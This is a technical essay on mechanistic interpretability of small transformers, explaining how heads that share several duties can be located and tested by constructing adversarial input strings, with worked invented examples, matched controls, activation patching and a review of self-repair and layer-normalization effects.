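The attention often goes to the wrong number. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are close together and in increasing order, the position of $x$ may attend more to $z$ than to $y$. In a plot of the attention pattern, the model would appear to skip $y$, but the model usually gives the right answer because of its OV table. Attending to a number raises that number's logit the most, but also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

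Let $p$ be the attention on $y$ and $q$ the attention on $z$. Full attention to either number would raise its own logit by $B$. Full attention to $z$ would also raise $y$ by $u$, and full attention to $y$ would lower $z$ by $v$. The contributions are then

$$\text{to } y:\; pB+qu \qquad\qquad \text{to } z:\; qB-pv$$

and, if $u$ is smaller than $B$, the correct answer $y$ comes out ahead whenever

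$$\frac{q}{p}<\frac{B+v}{B-u}$$

This example uses invented values of 10 for $B$, 4 for $u$ and 3 for $v$. If 40% of the attention goes to $y$ and 60% to $z$, $y$ receives a contribution of 6.4 and $z$ receives 4.8. A table that only copied would give them 4 and 6, and the model would answer incorrectly. With the extra entries, $z$ can receive up to about 2.2 times as much attention as $y$ before the answer changes.

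This correction works only when the wrong number is slightly larger than the right one. If the next number after 5 is 40 and the model attends to 48, the entries that favour numbers just below 48 may not favour 40. The model is also more likely to attend to the wrong number when the gap is large, because large gaps are rare in training. When ten numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 50, about 20% of neighbouring pairs in the sorted list differ by one, but only about 0.35% differ by more than 20. Lists with large jumps are therefore adversarial examples for the model.

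Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, measured the effect on a model with the same design. They divided the parts of the QK tables that matter for sorting into nine regions. The five regions for small steps each accounted for 3.3% to 30.1% of the training data and had average losses of 0.022 to 0.039. Three regions for large jumps each accounted for less than 0.5% and had average losses of 0.30 to 0.62. The remaining region, also for large jumps, never occurred in training. In that region and one of the three rare ones, scores on average rose with the size of the number, which is the opposite of what sorting requires.

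These errors are predictable from the mechanism and the training data, but they don't require an overloaded head. They occur because the model was trained on few large jumps.

Urdshals and Urdshals also suggest why the heads divide the numbers between them. To tell neighbouring numbers apart, a head needs attention scores that fall steeply from one number to the next. A head that covers a shorter range can have a steeper slope relative to the overall size of its scores. Across datasets whose average gaps differed by a factor of ten, the slope was roughly inversely proportional to the gap. Dividing the numbers also gave a simpler solution, by their measure of complexity, than heads with overlapping ranges, and the division appeared even without weight decay, a training method that favours small weights.

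Heads don't always divide the work this way. In a model trained on lists with smaller and less varied gaps, one head copied every number it attended to and the other suppressed every number it attended to. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average slightly increased the loss but didn't change the accuracy. Someone choosing a target from the OV tables alone might well pick this head because its negative entries are so clear, even though it contributes little to the model's performance.

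*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in models with two layers, one head per layer, and MLP layers. Training runs that differed only in their random starting weights produced two different solutions. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the others failed completely.

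Models that used only one attention layer sometimes gave the right answer while attending most to the wrong number. The researchers suspect that attention selects a few candidates and the MLP layers choose among them. Random test lists didn't reveal that these models, when trained on lists of 16 numbers, could not sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers, where all the candidates are close together. Models that used both attention layers could sort these runs.

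Both kinds of model handled gaps up to a certain size and then failed abruptly. Models trained on longer lists, where gaps are smaller, failed at smaller gaps. A designer therefore has to know what a model was trained on as well as what its heads do.

Adding a second head to each layer removed another failure. Models with one head per layer that relied on a single attention layer did badly on lists longer than those in training. After the change, the models still needed only one attention layer, but all of them sorted long lists. This is consistent with the single head having had too much to do, but Gatmiry and colleagues don't trace the original errors to a conflict between particular duties.

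### Shared heads in language models

A head with several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. In attention superposition, a model spreads its behaviours across heads, so one behaviour needs several heads and one head contributes to several behaviours. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out in its abstract that both undermine the practice of assigning a role to each head from its attention map.

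The clearest example of a polysemantic head comes from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to a previous one. On a broader sample of text, the same head also attends between the parts of split years and split words. For example, the tokenizer divides 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

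To check that these behaviours were distinct, the researchers looked at the head's queries, keys and outputs, and found that the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. But the description "connects split years" is not accurate enough to predict the head's attention. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. An input built around 1993 would probably fail to engage the head, for a reason that didn't show up in the examples the researchers had looked at.

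The three behaviours start from different tokens: a newline, a three-digit number or the end of a word. Each position holds only one of these, so the behaviours are unlikely to compete, much like the paired duties in the unique-token counter. Luger and colleagues add that the behaviours' outputs need not interfere, because a head can write in many directions and later layers may be able to distinguish its behaviours from its output alone. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to interpret it.

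A head's role can also change with the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) studies prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. Earlier research had divided the relevant heads into "context heads", which favour the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour the learned one. The paper found that half of the most influential context heads in one kind of conflict had the opposite effect in another. A duty measured on one set of prompts may therefore be missing or reversed on the attacker's input.

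The case for attention superposition began with toy models. In January 2024, Anthropic described one that had to use two attention heads to reproduce the combined output of five. It learned to mix the five heads' attention patterns and OV weights, and arranged them in a regular geometry like the one that appears when neural networks store more features than they have dimensions. This happened when the OV weights were sparse (mostly zero) and tended not to happen when they were dense. With sparse weights, two behaviours would less often affect the same part of the output at once, so sharing heads would usually cause little interference.

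That is encouraging for a person constructing inputs, because a model can share a head between duties without much harm if they rarely coincide, and a hand-built sequence can make them coincide. However, the toy model doesn't demonstrate such a failure, because it received finished attention patterns and mixed them linearly, so its behaviours never had to compete in a softmax.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer that represented the layer's computation as 100,000 features, each able to use any combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers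 said this moderately increased their belief in superposition, but asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also found that features covering two layers together were more efficient than separate features for each layer, which suggests that some behaviours are spread across layers as well as heads.

Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) provides stronger evidence that behaviours spread across heads. It breaks a model's weights into small components without assuming that each belongs to one head, and finds that the components in attention layers usually span several heads. One example is attending to the previous token, which researchers often treat as the job of a single head.

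If a behaviour is spread out in this way, a collision in one head may remove only part of it. Changing one head can also make others more or less useful. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small model whose second-layer heads gave, on average, about 80% of their attention to the correct token. Sharpening a single head's attention often made the whole model worse. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition among the heads. Either way, the result means that one can't estimate the combined effect of several heads by adding up their separate effects.

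None of these studies shows a language model giving a wrong answer because two duties collided in a head. They give good evidence that heads have several behaviours and that behaviours extend over several heads, but this doesn't establish that the behaviours interfere with each other. Luger and colleagues mention one reason for the gap, which is that they have studied attention between only one pair of tokens at a time. This can't reveal effects that depend on competition among several source tokens. They would like to know how often heads use that competition to give one token priority over another.

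### Three conditions for a useful target

These cases suggest a test for choosing a head to attack. It should meet three conditions:

1. Some valid input requires both duties at the same destination position.
2. At that position, the duties compete for the same attention weights, or their outputs push the answer in opposite directions.
3. No other head makes up for what the overloaded head fails to do.

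Writing down where the model needs the result of each duty shows whether the duties share a destination. It isn't enough for both source tokens to appear in the string, as the unique-token counter shows. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that when the correct output at a fixed destination depends on a combination of source tokens, not just the sum of their separate effects, the model tends to spread the work over several heads that interfere with each other.

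The QK table shows whether two duties compete for attention. From the chosen destination, both source tokens should have high scores, so that each takes weight from the other. Repetition can strengthen the competition. Gatmiry and colleagues give the relevant calculation for models that find the smallest number in a list. If the right token has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of a rival has score $a_2$, the right token gets more attention than all the copies together only if

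$$a_1-a_2>\log n$$

A token needs a score about 2.1 higher than a competing token's to match the combined attention weight of eight copies of that competitor. A token that easily outweighs one copy can therefore be outweighed by several together, even though no individual score changes.

To check whether two duties compete in the output, an attacker can calculate how each changes the difference between the logit of the correct answer and that of the predicted wrong answer. Duties that both raise or both lower this difference are no use to an attacker. Duties that write in separate directions, as those of the line-width head seem to, may still compete for attention.

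Ablation can show whether other heads compensate when one fails, but the test inputs should resemble the planned attack. In most of the two-layer sorting models that relied on both attention layers, removing the second layer ruined accuracy on random lists but had no effect on predictions where the next number was larger by just one. An average over random lists would therefore make the second head look essential to an attack that uses only those predictions, even though it has no influence on them. Conversely, backup heads, which become active when another head is missing, can make a necessary head look dispensable.

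Applied to the heads described so far, the test gives the following results:

| Shared head | Duties needed at one position | Duties compete there | No cover from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" | No | Yes, in the output | Other paths may correct it |
| Unique-token counter, first-layer head 0 | No | No | Not tested |
| Unique-token counter, second-layer head 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
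| Sorting head with close numbers | Yes | Yes, for attention | Its own OV table usually compensates |
| Line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Apparently not | Not tested | Not tested |
| Letter model, head 1.0 for a and c | Yes | Yes, for attention | Yes, according to the map |

The head for "keep" shows that sharing can cause errors without meeting the first condition. After "keep … in", only one of the two idioms fits, but the head's output also supports the other because the OV table can't exclude it. A person can build a test from this, but the head isn't overloaded, and the answer changes only if the wrong word still scores highest after the rest of the model has contributed.

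An attack on a head that meets all three conditions may still fail, because the collision also has to shift the logits by more than the correct answer's lead. In the invented sorting example, the right answer wins with only 40% of the attention, so a designer who predicted an error from the attention pattern alone would be wrong.

Head 1.0 in the letter model is the most promising candidate. When both a and c have repeated, attention to the repeated a's leaves less for the repeated c's. If this weakens the suppression of c too much, the model should answer c even though c has repeated.

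## Writing a sequence that gives one head two incompatible duties

To overload head 1.0 of the letter model, a string has to make the head lower one of the head's two letters, a and c, and raise the other at the same position. In "acaaaaaabe", a repeats and c is the first letter that does not, so the correct answer at the last position is c. Based on McDougall's map of the heads, the model might answer b instead.

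That output and all the others given below for this model are predictions, not reported results. McDougall's summary of the solution explains the positive and negative paths but contains no string on which the model fails.

### Choosing the letters, their order and the length

Either letter could repeat, but the map gives better support for a. It traces the suppression of a through heads 0.2 and 1.0 but doesn't identify the first-layer head that marks a repeated c, so a string that repeated c would depend partly on a guess. If a repeats, c has to be the correct answer, so it must occur exactly once and before any other unrepeated letter.

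The string also needs a plausible wrong answer, which here is b. It occurs once, later than c, and is handled by head 1.2. If the repeated a's attract attention in head 1.0 but not in head 1.2, they will reduce the evidence for c but not for b. The author should check this in head 1.2's QK table before going further. The model records early letters at later positions, so the final e helps b by providing the only position after it.

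Putting every a before c, as in "aaaaaaacbe", involves a trade-off. Causal attention guarantees that no a can carry evidence for c, so any attention that head 1.0 gives to the a's is taken away from c. But from the second letter to the seventh, no letter has occurred exactly once, so the rule "name the first unrepeated letter" gives no answer there. The string also puts c in eighth place, and because the model favours early letters, it might miss c for that reason alone.

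The sequence "acaaaaaabe" avoids both problems. The correct answer is a at the first two positions and c from the third onward, and c comes early. The drawback is that the later a's might carry some evidence for c.

The author increases the pull of a by repeating it. The author can't edit the QK table, but six copies have the same pull as one copy with a score about 1.8 higher. People who attack image models have more freedom. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) optimizes small image patches until as many queries as possible in a head attend to the patch, which draws attention away from the rest of the image and encourages wrong predictions. The attack targets the attention scores directly because ordinary gradient attacks work mostly through the values and barely change the attention weights.

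The string can be shorter than the training strings. Later letters can't affect the output at an earlier position, so if the model normally reads longer strings, the author can add any letters after the e and still read the output at position 10.

However, if all ten letters are equally likely at every position, only about one random ten-letter string in 11,000 has seven or more copies of any letter. The training data may have included few such strings, so the model could fail on them for reasons unrelated to head 1.0. The matched control therefore has to be just as unusual. "dcddddddbe" replaces every a with d, which belongs to head 1.1, and changes nothing else.

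| | Adversarial string | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| String | acaaaaaabe | dcddddddbe |
| Correct answer at position 10 | c | c |
| Head that suppresses the repeated letter | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Head that boosts c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted output | b | c |

The author should write this table before running either string. An answer of a would also be an error, but it would mean the model failed to suppress a, which is the one thing head 1.0 should still do well here. An answer of e would be hard to explain from the map, since e comes after b and has less evidence in its favour. Neither error would confirm the prediction. If the model answered b on both strings, the error would not come from a and c sharing a head.

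### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. From the last position, head 1.0 gives a score of 2 to each repeated a, 1 to c, and 0 to letters that belong to other heads. Attending fully to c would add 10 to c's logit. The rest of the model adds 1 to b's logit and nothing to c's. For simplicity, the head attends only to c and the letters listed in the first column.

| Letters competing with c | Weight on c | Added to c's logit | Logit of b | Answer |
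|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated a's | 0.155 | 1.6 | 1 | c |
| Six repeated a's | 0.058 | 0.6 | 1 | b |
| Six letters of other heads | 0.312 | 3.1 | 1 | c |

In the middle row, the exponentiated scores are 7.39 for each of the six a's and 2.72 for c, for a total of 47.1, so c gets 2.72/47.1 = 0.058 of the attention. If six letters of other heads replace the a's, c gets more than five times as much. The number of extra letters therefore matters less than how highly head 1.0 scores them.

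Going from two repeated a's to six suppresses a only slightly more. The total weight on the a's rises from 0.84 to 0.94, so a's penalty grows by about 12%, while c loses 63% of its boost. Most of the head's attention is already on a after two repeats, so the additional copies mainly reduce the attention left for c.

The same calculation shows how many copies the string needs. Let $s_a$ and $s_c$ be the scores of a repeated a and of c, let $B$ be the boost from full attention to c, and let $r$ be the amount by which the rival leads c before head 1.0 contributes. With $n$ repeated a's and no other letters, c wins if

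$$\frac{B\,e^{s_c}}{n\,e^{s_a}+e^{s_c}}>r$$

For positive $r$, this is the same as

$$n<e^{s_c-s_a}\left(\frac{B}{r}-1\right)$$

With the invented values, the right-hand side is 3.3, so c should stay ahead of b with three repeated a's and fall behind at the fourth. If $r$ is zero or negative, no number of a's is enough, because taking attention away from c can reduce its boost almost to zero but can't make it negative. An author who finds that b never leads c outside head 1.0 should look for a different rival before adding more a's.

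### When the repeated letters help the correct answer

In the letter model, the evidence for c is spread over later positions, including the repeated a's in "acaaaaaabe", whereas the example treats c as a single position for head 1.0 to attend to. If the repeated a's hold marks for both c and a, head 1.0 can perform both duties at once by attending to them. The unique-token counter similarly avoids competition by keeping several marks in one vector.

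In another invented example, each repeated a gives c 5% of its first-layer attention, because most of its attention goes to earlier a's. Other letters after c give c 20%. Head 1.0 scores each repeated a at 2 and everything else, including the question mark at the start, at 0. The full path would add 10 to c's logit.

In the adversarial string, the six repeated a's get 90% of head 1.0's attention, and b and e together get 4%. The contribution to c is

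$$10\times(0.90\times0.05+0.04\times0.20)=0.53$$

In the control, all eleven positions get equal attention, and eight of them come after c. The contribution is 10 × 8/11 × 0.20, or about 1.45. A rival with a lead of 1 would win in the adversarial string and lose in the control, as planned.

But if each repeated a gave 15% of its first-layer attention to c instead of 5%, c would receive 1.4 in the adversarial string and win there too. The break-even share is about 10%. The attack is most likely to fail this way, and the author can check in advance by measuring how much first-layer attention the later a's give to c. If the share is too high, "aaaaaaacbe" removes the problem, but it has the missing labels and late c described earlier. Its control is "dddddddcbe".

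### Three ways for the correct answer to lose

So far, c has lost because the repeated a's took attention that would have boosted it. Head 1.0 could also cause an error by lowering the correct answer, or by failing to lower a wrong one. Logit attribution can distinguish these cases if the author compares the adversarial string with its control:

| Cause of the error | Head 1.0's contribution to the correct answer | Head 1.0's contribution to the wrong answer |
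|---|---|---|
| Lost boost | Positive, but smaller than in the control | About the same as in the control |
| Stray suppression | Lower than in the control, with negative amounts from the repeated letters | About the same as in the control |
| Rival not suppressed enough | About the same as in the control | Negative, but closer to zero than in the control |

A lost boost should also be visible in the attention weights. The positions that support c receive less attention, although each unit of attention to them contributes as much as before. If the weights on those positions have not fallen, this explanation is wrong, regardless of the model's answer.

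Stray suppression happens when the output that lowers a also lowers c. It would appear in the path's OV table as a negative entry for the effect of a repeated a on c's logit. Even a small entry can matter, because the repeated a's get nearly all the attention. In the first invented example, six a's left c with a boost of 0.58. If full attention to the a's also lowered c by 1, they would subtract 0.94, and the head's total contribution to c would be −0.36. A positive entry of the same size would raise the total to 1.52 and preserve the correct answer.

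Overlapping output directions could produce a negative entry. Suppose the unembedding vectors for a and c have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.2. If a head writes in the direction opposite to a's vector and lowers a's logit by 5, it also lowers c's logit by 1. The drop in c's logit affects the answer only if b's logit falls by less, because shifting all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output.

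Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show more generally that adversarial perturbations exploit the interference this kind of overlap causes, so the pattern of a successful attack can be predicted from how the features are arranged. Some features have to overlap when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. It is less clear that this applies to the letter model, because ten letters fit without overlap into a vector of ten or more entries, although training may not arrange them that way.

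Attention-only transformers trained on a simpler letter task show that suppression can fall on the correct answer. Each string is a random block of six letters repeated four times, and the model predicts the next letter. A letter rarely follows itself in these strings, so the direct path from embedding to unembedding lowers the current letter's logit, and several heads lower it further. But in a block such as "AABBCC", half of the next letters are the same as the current one.

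Strings built from doubled letters raised the average loss from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model with modified keys, and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model. These strings are valid inputs and were found by analyzing the weights. The result shows that such analysis can find failures, but it doesn't show that an overloaded head causes them, because the clearest source of the suppression is the direct path.

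The string "cbaaaaaaac" tests the remaining possibility, that the model doesn't suppress a rival enough. Both a and c have repeated by the last position, so the correct answer is b. The answer was c up to the ninth position, and the positions between the two c's may still hold evidence for it. Head 1.0 has to suppress a and c at the same time. The predicted wrong answer is c, and the control is "cbdddddddc".

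Suppose that head 1.0 gives a score of 2 to the second c and to each of the six repeated a's, and that full attention to the second c would lower c's logit by 10. If we ignore all other positions, the second c gets one-seventh of the attention, which lowers c's logit by about 1.4. In the control, the six repeated d's have a score of 0, so the second c gets about 55% of the attention and c's logit falls by about 5.5. If the rest of the model makes c's logit 3 higher than b's, c wins only in the adversarial string.

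Head 1.0 carries much of the old evidence behind c's lead of 3 as well as the suppression, and the repeated a's take attention from both. If c had no other support, crowding the head would shrink the boost and the penalty together, and c might end up near zero, behind b. The attack works only if c has enough support from outside head 1.0, for instance from the direct path or from first-layer heads that write straight to the output. "acaaaaaabe" doesn't have this difficulty, because its rival gets its support from head 1.2, so the map gives a better reason to expect an error on that string.

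### Reading the attribution

An author who looks only at the difference between c and b may overlook what else the head is doing. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* found that, on misclassified inputs with the letter A, three heads in the circuit under study pushed away from the correct answer, head 10.10 much more than the other two. It then measured that head's output along the direction of each capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q. The same measurement for head 1.0 takes only ten numbers and would show whether the head's output favours b directly or only gives c too little support. For "acaaaaaabe", the prediction is that it only gives c too little support.

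Logit attribution can mislead when later parts of the model undo what earlier parts wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al.) identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. The removed output still appears in the attribution as a contribution to the logits, though it no longer affects the answer. Head 1.0 is in the last layer of the letter model, so no later layer can erase its output. However, any of the three second-layer heads could cancel the direct contributions of heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2.

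Layer normalization causes a smaller problem, because its scale differs between the adversarial string and the control. The author should calculate each contribution using the scale from the same run, then check whether a drop in c's boost comes from the attention weights or only from the rescaling.

### Failures in the palindrome model

Anyone can run the proposed strings with the setup code McDougall published for the letter model. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series inspired by McDougall's, offers newer models to try the method on and includes pre-trained weights with every puzzle.

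An earlier model in McDougall's series decides whether a sequence is a palindrome. It has two layers with two heads each. Every input has 22 positions, including a start and an end marker, which leaves ten pairs of symbols to compare. Acelas reports that the model failed on certain sets of sequences but does not list them. Acelas also reports that reverse engineering indicates a change to one first-layer head could make the model perfectly accurate.

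Acelas turned this into a repair exercise. The head's weights are all set to zero, and participants have to fill them in by hand, without gradient descent. To get every sequence right, they need to work out what the head should do on the sequences that the original model got wrong, which is most of what they would need to know to write an adversarial sequence. They still wouldn't know whether the original head failed because two duties conflicted or because it never learned one of them.

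A palindrome string would also be weaker evidence than a letter string. A palindrome model has only two possible answers, so predicting that it will fail already predicts which wrong answer it will give. To make up for this, a tester would have to predict the results for many sequences and their controls, or predict how far the logits should move.

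## Testing whether the overloaded head caused the error

Suppose the letter model does answer b to "acaaaaaabe". According to the map, the repeated a's took up head 1.0's attention and left too little for c. But the model might do badly with any letter that occurs seven times, or a different head might have caused the error. Running more strings can rule out some of these alternatives, but testing the others requires changing values inside the model.

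### Matched controls

The control "dcddddddbe" differs from the adversarial string only in its repeated letter, d, which belongs to head 1.1. If the model outputs c for the control, then rarity, length and letter positions alone can't explain the error. If it outputs b, the overload explanation is wrong.

One successful control doesn't rule out that the letter a itself caused the error, so the author should try other repeated letters. "fcffffffbe", "jcjjjjjjbe" and "gcggggggbe" should all give c. The lead over b should be larger in the last one, because g shares head 1.2 with b and competes with b's evidence for that head's attention.

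The author can also swap the two letters within head 1.0. In "caccccccbe", c repeats and a is correct, so the same two duties conflict. "dfddddddba" creates the conflict in head 1.1 instead. Each letter has its own entries in the QK and OV tables, so the author has to redo the calculation before running each string. If the tables predict b for "caccccccbe" and the model outputs a, the account is wrong somewhere, even if it was right about the first string. There are 90 ways to choose a repeated letter and a different correct letter, and most of the errors should fall among the 26 in which the two letters share a head.

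### Adding one repeated letter at a time

The explanation also predicts how the error develops as the load on head 1.0 increases. The author can test this at a fixed length by starting with one repeated a and five d's between c and b, then replacing the d's with repeated a's one at a time. The table uses the earlier invented scores, 2 for a repeated a, 1 for c and 0 for d, and again ignores the other positions. Before head 1.0 contributes, b leads c by 1.

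| String | Repeated a's | Added to c's logit | Higher logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| acadddddbe | 1 | 1.80 | c |
| acaaddddbe | 2 | 1.26 | c |
| acaaadddbe | 3 | 0.97 | b |
| acaaaaddbe | 4 | 0.79 | b |
| acaaaaadbe | 5 | 0.67 | b |
| acaaaaaabe | 6 | 0.58 | b |

The first added `a` lowers `c` by 0.54 and the last by only 0.09, because by then the softmax already gives most of the attention to `a`. The author should compare the logits of `c` and `b` directly, since the single `d` in the fifth string is also an unrepeated letter and might have the highest logit.

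A gradual decline isn't enough to confirm overload, because strings with more copies of one letter are also rarer. The author needs a second series that replaces the d's of "dcddddddbe" with g's. Head 1.0's contribution to c should hardly change in that series. If c's boost falls just as much there, or doesn't fall in the first series, competition from the a's is not the cause.

Changing the number of a's also changes their positions, which can affect a model's output even when the counts stay the same. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of two symbols. Reordering the symbols without changing their counts shifted the logit difference between two answer words by 0.32 to 1.85. For the letter model, "acaaaaddbe" and "acddaaaabe" contain the same letters in a different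 order. If head 1.0's scores depend mainly on letters, it should add about the same amount to c in both. A large difference would mean that the account has left out an effect of position.

### Where the lost logit went

In the first invented example, the logit for c is 2.1 higher than the logit for b in the control and 0.4 lower in the adversarial string. The overload explanation holds only if logit attribution shows that most of this 2.5 drop comes from head 1.0 adding less to c. If head 1.2 adds 2.5 more to b instead, the string still exposes a real weakness, but the error comes from head 1.2 rather than head 1.0.

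The author should then break down head 1.0's share by path. Evidence for c can reach that head through several first-layer heads, and a drop confined to the path through head 0.2 would suggest that the error began in the first layer.

### Patching attention and values separately

Head 1.0 could add less to c either because it attends less to the positions that support c or because the values at those positions support c less. Two patches can test these explanations separately, since the two strings have the same length. The first copies head 1.0's attention weights at the last position from the control run into the adversarial run and keeps the adversarial values. The second keeps the adversarial weights and copies the control values.

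In one of the two invented examples from the previous stage, head 1.0 attends directly to c, while in the other it collects evidence for c from later letters.

| Attention weights | Values | Added to c: direct attention | Added to c: evidence on later letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Control | Adversarial | 3.12 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial | Control | 0.58 | 1.88 |
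| Control | Control | 3.12 | 1.45 |

Without head 1.0, b leads c by 1, so the head must favor c by more than 1 for c to overtake b. With direct attention, the control's attention weights put c ahead and its values make no difference, as expected if the overloaded head caused the error.

When the evidence is on later letters, the attention patch barely helps and the value patch puts c ahead, because the repeated a's hold much less evidence for c than the control's d's do. In that case, the overloaded head could be 0.2, which has to both mark the repeated a's and record the early c. The model would have given the predicted wrong answer and the control would have worked, but the author would have blamed the wrong head. The next test would be to copy head 0.2's attention weights from the control at the positions of the repeated a's.

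The value patch would also put c ahead if the a's were lowering c's logit. To tell this from missing evidence, the tester has to measure what the a positions contribute to c's logit before the patch. That contribution is negative if the a's are lowering the logit and close to zero if the evidence is missing. Copying only the attention weights would do little to stop the a's from lowering c's logit, because in the direct-attention example the six a's would still receive 69% of the attention.

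Even a successful attention patch may not make the model answer c. The patch takes attention away from the repeated a's, which also weakens the suppression of a, so the model might answer a instead. The author should therefore predict that c's logit will overtake b's, and should report a's logit separately.

Because head 1.0 is in the last layer, the author can calculate the effects of these patches by hand from the attention weights and OV entries. Running the patches mainly checks that calculation and the effect of normalization. The author can also patch in a mix of the two sets of attention weights, such as their average. Head 1.0's contribution is linear in its attention weights, so c's logit should change linearly with the mix if the final normalization scale stays fixed. Patching a first-layer head is different because it can change where every second-layer head attends.

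If no control has the same length, the author can use the method from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on all the positions it can attend to. This tests whether it matters which positions the head attends to, but it doesn't show where the head would have attended without the repeated letters.

### Self-repair and the limits of ablation

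Ablating head 1.0 can't confirm a lost boost. In the direct-attention example, the head still adds about 0.6 to c and strongly lowers a, so removing it would lower c slightly and might lead the model to answer a. If the model does answer c after ablation, the head's output was hurting c relative to its rivals, which supports stray suppression.

In larger models, when researchers remove one component, later components often change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important head look unimportant. *Interpretability in the Wild* found the first known case in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads contributed more after the researchers removed the "name movers", the heads that copy the correct name to the output.

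In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. When an attention layer lost its contribution to the top answer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the loss predicted the size of the response best at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without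 it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual heads on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Removing heads in the later layers of several model families led to self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

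Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair can occur without another component taking over the missing head's work. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found that small sets of neurons often account for much of the self-repair in this way. Attention heads can do the same. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

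Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later tested the compensation directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those heads at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57, which shows that their response had been limiting the drop. Removing 16 other sets of three heads that did about as much damage did not single out the same backup heads, so the response wasn't a general reaction to damage.

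Whether backup heads really switch on is less clear. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model, as in the example with the neuron. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and moved the neurons that mattered most gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the original value and −1 at the opposite one, a later component's contribution follows

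$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component works against those neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate values that the researchers had held back. A component that switched on only after a large loss would have produced a bend.

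Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that removing GPT-2 Small's name movers did not affect all its backup heads alike. It raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 but hardly changed the effects of three backup heads that behave much like name movers. The label "backup head" therefore covers both heads that respond to the loss and heads that were already doing work similar to the name movers'.

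In the letter model, no later head or MLP layer can compensate for removing head 1.0, so only the final normalization can respond. But all three second-layer heads can respond to removing head 0.2. The author should measure head 0.2's direct contribution by holding the second-layer heads at their original outputs, then release them one at a time to see which ones compensate.

### Layer normalization as a rival explanation

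Rushing and Nanda give a formula for the effect of the final normalization when a last-layer head is removed. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization scales before and after, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number when it normalizes, and the other components' contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$, the old divisor over the new one, is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 0.51 at the new scale, but the rescaling adds 0.20 to the original logit, so the logit falls by only 0.31 and the 2% change in scale hides nearly 40% of the drop.

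Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and measured the ratio on the tokens where that head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was an average output, and 100% when it was zeros. They estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they consider this figure only a rough indication.

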